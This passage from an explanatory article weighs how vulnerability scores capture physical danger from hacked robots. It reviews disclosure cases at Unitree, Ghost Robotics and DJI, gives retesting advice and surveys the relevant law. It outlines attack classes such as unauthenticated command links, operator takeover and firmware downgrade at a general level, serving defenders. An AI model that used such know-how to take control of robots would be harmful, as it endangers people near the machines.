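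One of their examples is a device that plugs into a car and accepts commands over Wi-Fi, with a default password that owners don't have to change. An attacker might use it to crash the car, yet the flaw scored only 7.6. The score is low partly because the analysts rated the attacker's power to alter data as low, which is odd because the attacker can send commands to a moving car. A high rating would raise the score to 8.3 under the existing scoring system.

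A missing authorisation check in Robotis robots scored 9.1 because an attacker could exploit it over a network. The affected robots include the OP2, a humanoid less than half a metre tall. The flaw in the 41-kilogram G1 scored 7.3, so anyone using the scores to judge physical danger would rank the two flaws in the wrong order.

CVSS 4.0, which FIRST, an international forum of security teams, released in 2023, deals with safety in two places. One is an optional field that the person publishing a flaw can fill in. CERT/CC's *Safety* defines it as a measure of potential harm to humans or the environment. The publisher marks it "present" if the consequences could be at least "marginal" under IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics, and "negligible" if not. The field doesn't change the score, as Tarlogic points out. Leaving it empty doesn't mean the flaw is harmless, according to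 the standard's text as reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*.

The owner of a robot can also adjust the score for a particular site. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* includes a "safety" value for cases in which someone could predictably suffer an injury, and this value does affect the score. It makes sense to leave this adjustment to the owner, because a finder in another country can't know whether a robot works behind a fence or in a school.

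People often leave the safety fields empty. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth chain of the UniBLEed attack at 7.7, with no safety value and no impact beyond the robot. This rating is accurate for the computers but leaves out the risk to people standing nearby.

The "present" value is also broad, covering everything from a serious injury to several deaths. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* is a more detailed scale that separately describes physical harm, the state of the operator and damage to the machine. Its "catastrophic" level includes multiple deaths. For a red team's report, that scale would be more useful than RVSS or the CVSS field, because the owner could see what kind of harm the testers expected.

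### The same flaw in a vacuum and a humanoid

Suppose a robot vacuum and a humanoid both accept movement commands from anyone on the local network. The answers to the basic CVSS questions are the same for both, so they get the same score. But a 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. A 41-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 46 joules, some 250 times as much, and it can also fall on somebody.

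A tester would normally rate the safety impact as negligible for the vacuum and present for the humanoid. The vacuum might need a higher rating if it operates at the top of a staircase used by a frail person.

The vacuum could still be the more urgent repair. The owner who accidentally gained access to other people's DJI vacuums in February 2026 could see floor plans and live video and control about 6,700 machines, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. A flaw that exposes thousands of homes is serious even if no vacuum can hurt anyone. Owners are better off with separate ratings for data and injury than with a single number that combines them.

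### What 255 records can show

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026 that collects known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. VicOne, the company behind the stress test at DEF CON 34, helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November and includes 255 records about robots specifically.

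| Finding | Robot records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The group judged that the flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

For AI software, 90% of the records had a confirmed fix. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, including those for AI software, only eight required someone to touch the hardware.

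The group stresses that the safety figure is its own judgement and doesn't come from proven attacks. The fix figure is also uncertain, because a missing confirmation doesn't prove that a flaw is still open. The number of flaws that are both dangerous and easy to reach can't be worked out from the published totals. The 167 easy-to-reach flaws might include all 81 dangerous ones or none of them, since the two counts add up to 248, less than the total of 255.

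The database counts flaws, and one robot can have many, so its figures don't show that 65.5% of robots are open to attack over a network. The three consumer robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested in March 2026 had 38 reported vulnerabilities between them. If all 38 were in the database, those three products would account for 15% of its robot records.

Researchers also choose what to test. They buy robots they can afford, such as Unitree's, and few people can take apart a $75,000 factory installation. They may prefer wireless attacks, which are more impressive than flaws that require a screwdriver, so the small number of recorded hardware flaws probably partly reflects what researchers choose to look for. A robot may have no records because nobody has examined it or because testers found nothing.

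Whether a flaw is published also depends on the manufacturer. In 2018, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues found hardly any robot flaws in the official register and blamed this partly on manufacturers' reluctance to show weakness publicly. If one company invited testers, published 20 flaws and repaired 18, while another ignored every report and published nothing, the first would look worse in the register, although its customers would probably be safer.

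Testers can still use the records to see which kinds of flaw recur and what to try on a similar robot. To estimate how many robots are vulnerable, researchers would have to pick models at random, test each one for the same length of time and publish the results even when they found no flaws.

### What makers did with the reports

The researchers who found UniPwn first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!, Unitree indicated in July that a fix might take years. The researchers published their findings in September. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the issues and would soon release an update (Pandaily, *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, 2025). AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates had not fixed CVE-2025-35027.

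The next case went better. In late October 2025, Olivier Laflamme and a colleague found a flaw in the Go2 robot dog and asked Unitree where to report it. According to *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), the company replied the next day. In November it reproduced the attack and a second one, and opened a security response centre. The fix arrived on 24 February 2026, 118 days after the first message and three days before the publication date in Laflamme's timeline. Many owners can't have had time to install it before then. Unitree will probably leave one of the two flaws open in the Go2's EDU version because of that version's purpose, as its buyers presumably want open access to write their own programs.

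That same week, AHA! published another Unitree flaw, weak protection of firmware updates, and a tool that exploits it. It had not told the company, citing "past hostility". That is understandable after the events of 2025, but by then Unitree's response centre had been open for three months and Laflamme was praising its staff. A private report with a short deadline would have taken the finder little effort and given owners a chance of a repair before the flaw became public.

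Laflamme then reported the UniBLEed flaws in the G1. Unitree blocked the cloud part of the attack in July 2026. Laflamme published in August, and the next day The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the robot itself. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

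Accounts of his reward differ. Paganini quotes a timeline in which Unitree paid $5,000 on 6 August, made up of $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the network attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700. A later payment could explain the difference, but neither account mentions one. Both amounts are small for three months' work. DJI paid a researcher $30,000 after the vacuum incident, but did not say which discovery the payment was for.

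#### A robot dog with no listed fix

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's October 2025 advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, describes three flaws in version 0.27.2. The worst, with a score of 9.2, let an attacker imitate the operator's tablet and send the robot any command, because the link had neither encryption nor a login. The robot accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and mobile-phone networks. Another flaw let an attacker plug a wireless access point into a socket on the robot's body and join its internal network.

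Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) added three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app:

- Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop (8.7).
- Someone with a modified app could join a session unnoticed while the real operator was still connected (7.7).
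- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control (8.7).

The last flaw is probably the worst for physical safety. An operator who has lost the connection can't correct a dangerous movement, or stop the robot if the stop command uses the same link. Yet this flaw has the same score as the open administration page. The score comes from INCIBE alone, since NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026) lists no assessment by the US database's own analysts.

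Both advisories state that no solution has been reported, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found the same wording for the 2026 flaws on 4 December. Ghost Robotics may not have repaired the flaws, or may have repaired them without telling INCIBE. The advisories don't record what the company replied. One refers to the robot's version and the other to the app's, so they don't show whether the 2025 flaws still exist. An owner should assume that all six flaws remain, keep the robot on an isolated network and have a way to stop it without the tablet.

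| Case | Maker's response | Repair status |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, several Unitree robots, 2025 | Unitree said in July that a fix might take years, and in September that it had fixed most issues | AHA! found CVE-2025-35027 still open on 7 October 2025 |
| Two flaws in Unitree's Go2, 2025–26 | Unitree replied in a day and reproduced both attacks | Update in February 2026; one flaw likely to remain in the EDU version |
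| UniBLEed, Unitree's G1 EDU, 2026 | Unitree paid a reward and added the missing cloud check | Cloud fixed in July; firmware of 1 September not checked by the finder |
| Vision 60, 2025 and 2026 | No reply recorded in the advisories | No solution reported |
| DJI vacuums, 2026 | DJI was already working on a fix, by its own account, and paid a reward | Updates released, with some concerns remaining at the time |

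### When a repair could hurt someone

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* sets a 90-day deadline for new vulnerabilities. A deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but a hasty repair to a robot can introduce a new danger.

The obvious repair for the missing login on the Vision 60 is to accept commands only from the logged-in operator. If that rule also covers the emergency stop, a bystander with a second tablet can no longer stop a runaway robot, and an expired password could lock everyone out. If the emergency stop needs no login, an attacker can keep halting the robot. Repeated halting is the lesser problem for most robots, but not for one that might fall down a flight of stairs when it stops.

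Added security checks can also take time. The warehouse robot in the earlier example, moving at 1.5 metres per second, stops with about 17 centimetres of its protective field to spare. If a new check delayed the stop signal by 0.1 seconds, the robot would travel another 15 centimetres and use nearly all of that margin. A delay of 0.2 seconds would take it past the edge of the field.

VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers robots and their simulations, asks finders for a detailed technical description and a proof of concept. For a flaw that can cause movement, the maker's safety engineers need more than that:

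- the exact model, hardware and software versions, and the access the attacker needs
- the movement that the testers measured, kept apart from any harm they only predict
- the safety functions that were switched on during the test, and what each one did
- the functions that a repair might disturb, such as stopping time, calibration or behaviour after a restart
- a temporary protection that owners can use immediately, such as unplugging a network cable, and any danger it creates
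- a proposed date for publication, and the conditions under which the finder would move it.

The finder and the maker can also publish in two steps. First they warn owners of the danger and tell them how to protect against it temporarily, without explaining the attack. They release the details once the maker has tested the repair and owners have had time to install it. The warning should come early if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker doesn't respond, a national body such as INCIBE can take over the coordination and at least warn the owners.

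The report also needs protection. Laflamme gave Unitree the details of the Go2 attack on an unlisted web page. Within days, someone had passed the address on, and a researcher at a Chinese security lab, apparently unaware that it was confidential, posted it publicly. Only Unitree had been given the address, so Laflamme knew the leak had started there.

#### How to retest a fix

A retest should begin on the old software. If the testers can't reproduce the attack there, its failure on the new version doesn't show that the update fixed the problem. They then install the update, repeat the attack exactly, and try variations of it.

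The Go2 case shows why the variations matter. Laflamme's first attack worked on version 1.1.7 but failed on 1.1.11, because the newer version hid the messages the attack relied on. The same day, the researchers found another way to reach the same faulty code. A tester who only repeated the original attack would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was fixed.

The testers should then check all the safety functions, including those the update wasn't supposed to change. They measure the stopping time over several runs and compare it with the time before the update, try the speed limits and the emergency stop, and see what the robot does when it restarts or loses its connection halfway through a movement. They should also find out whether someone can reinstall the old version. Laflamme and his colleague put older firmware on their own Go2 to study it, and an attacker with access to a robot might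 do the same to bring back a flaw.

Ideally, whoever found the flaw repeats the attack after the update, and a safety engineer who didn't write the update checks the robot's movement. Until someone has done both, the accurate status is "update released". The February 2026 repair of the Go2 and the September firmware for the G1 both have that status.

### What the law protects and requires

In the United States, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law. The research must aim to find or fix flaws, and the researcher must try to avoid harming anyone. The policy doesn't prevent a state prosecution or a lawsuit by the manufacturer, and the department can change it. A separate copyright exemption, renewed in October 2024 for three years, lets researchers bypass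 software locks on devices they have lawfully acquired.

Neither protection clearly covers experiments on strangers' robots. Sending a command to someone else's vacuum may count as unauthorised access to a computer. Listening to its messages may violate US wiretap law, which restricts the interception of communications and isn't covered by the 2022 policy. The Shark vacuum researcher was therefore in a much stronger legal position when he took over his own second vacuum than when he monitored a whole region.

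Belgium has gone further by writing protection into law. Since 2023, people there have been able to look for flaws without the owner's permission if they meet certain conditions, and a 2024 cybersecurity law kept this arrangement. They must not intend harm or do more than is necessary to prove the flaw. They must also send a first notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and get the centre's agreement before publishing. The protection applies only under Belgian law, so it may not fully cover tests on a robot in Brussels that depends on a server in another country.

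#### Two EU regulations

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device, including many robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

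A flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated doesn't trigger this duty, so UniBLEed probably wouldn't have triggered it. The Act's other main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. They will also have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Products designed exclusively for defence are exempt.

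The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date the EU corrected from 14 January. It requires control systems to withstand outsiders' "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" that could create a hazard. This partly fills a gap in ISO 12100, which excludes sabotage. Manufacturers must also protect safety-related software against deliberate corruption, and the machine must keep evidence of any intervention in that software.

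Under this regulation, a plant that repairs its own robot may take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modified machine. This can happen if the repair involves a change that the manufacturer didn't plan for, and that change creates a new hazard that calls for further protective measures. The plant therefore has good reason to isolate the robot while it waits for an official update. The EU has been revising several of its digital laws, so manufacturers and plants should check the current consolidated texts before relying on any of these dates.
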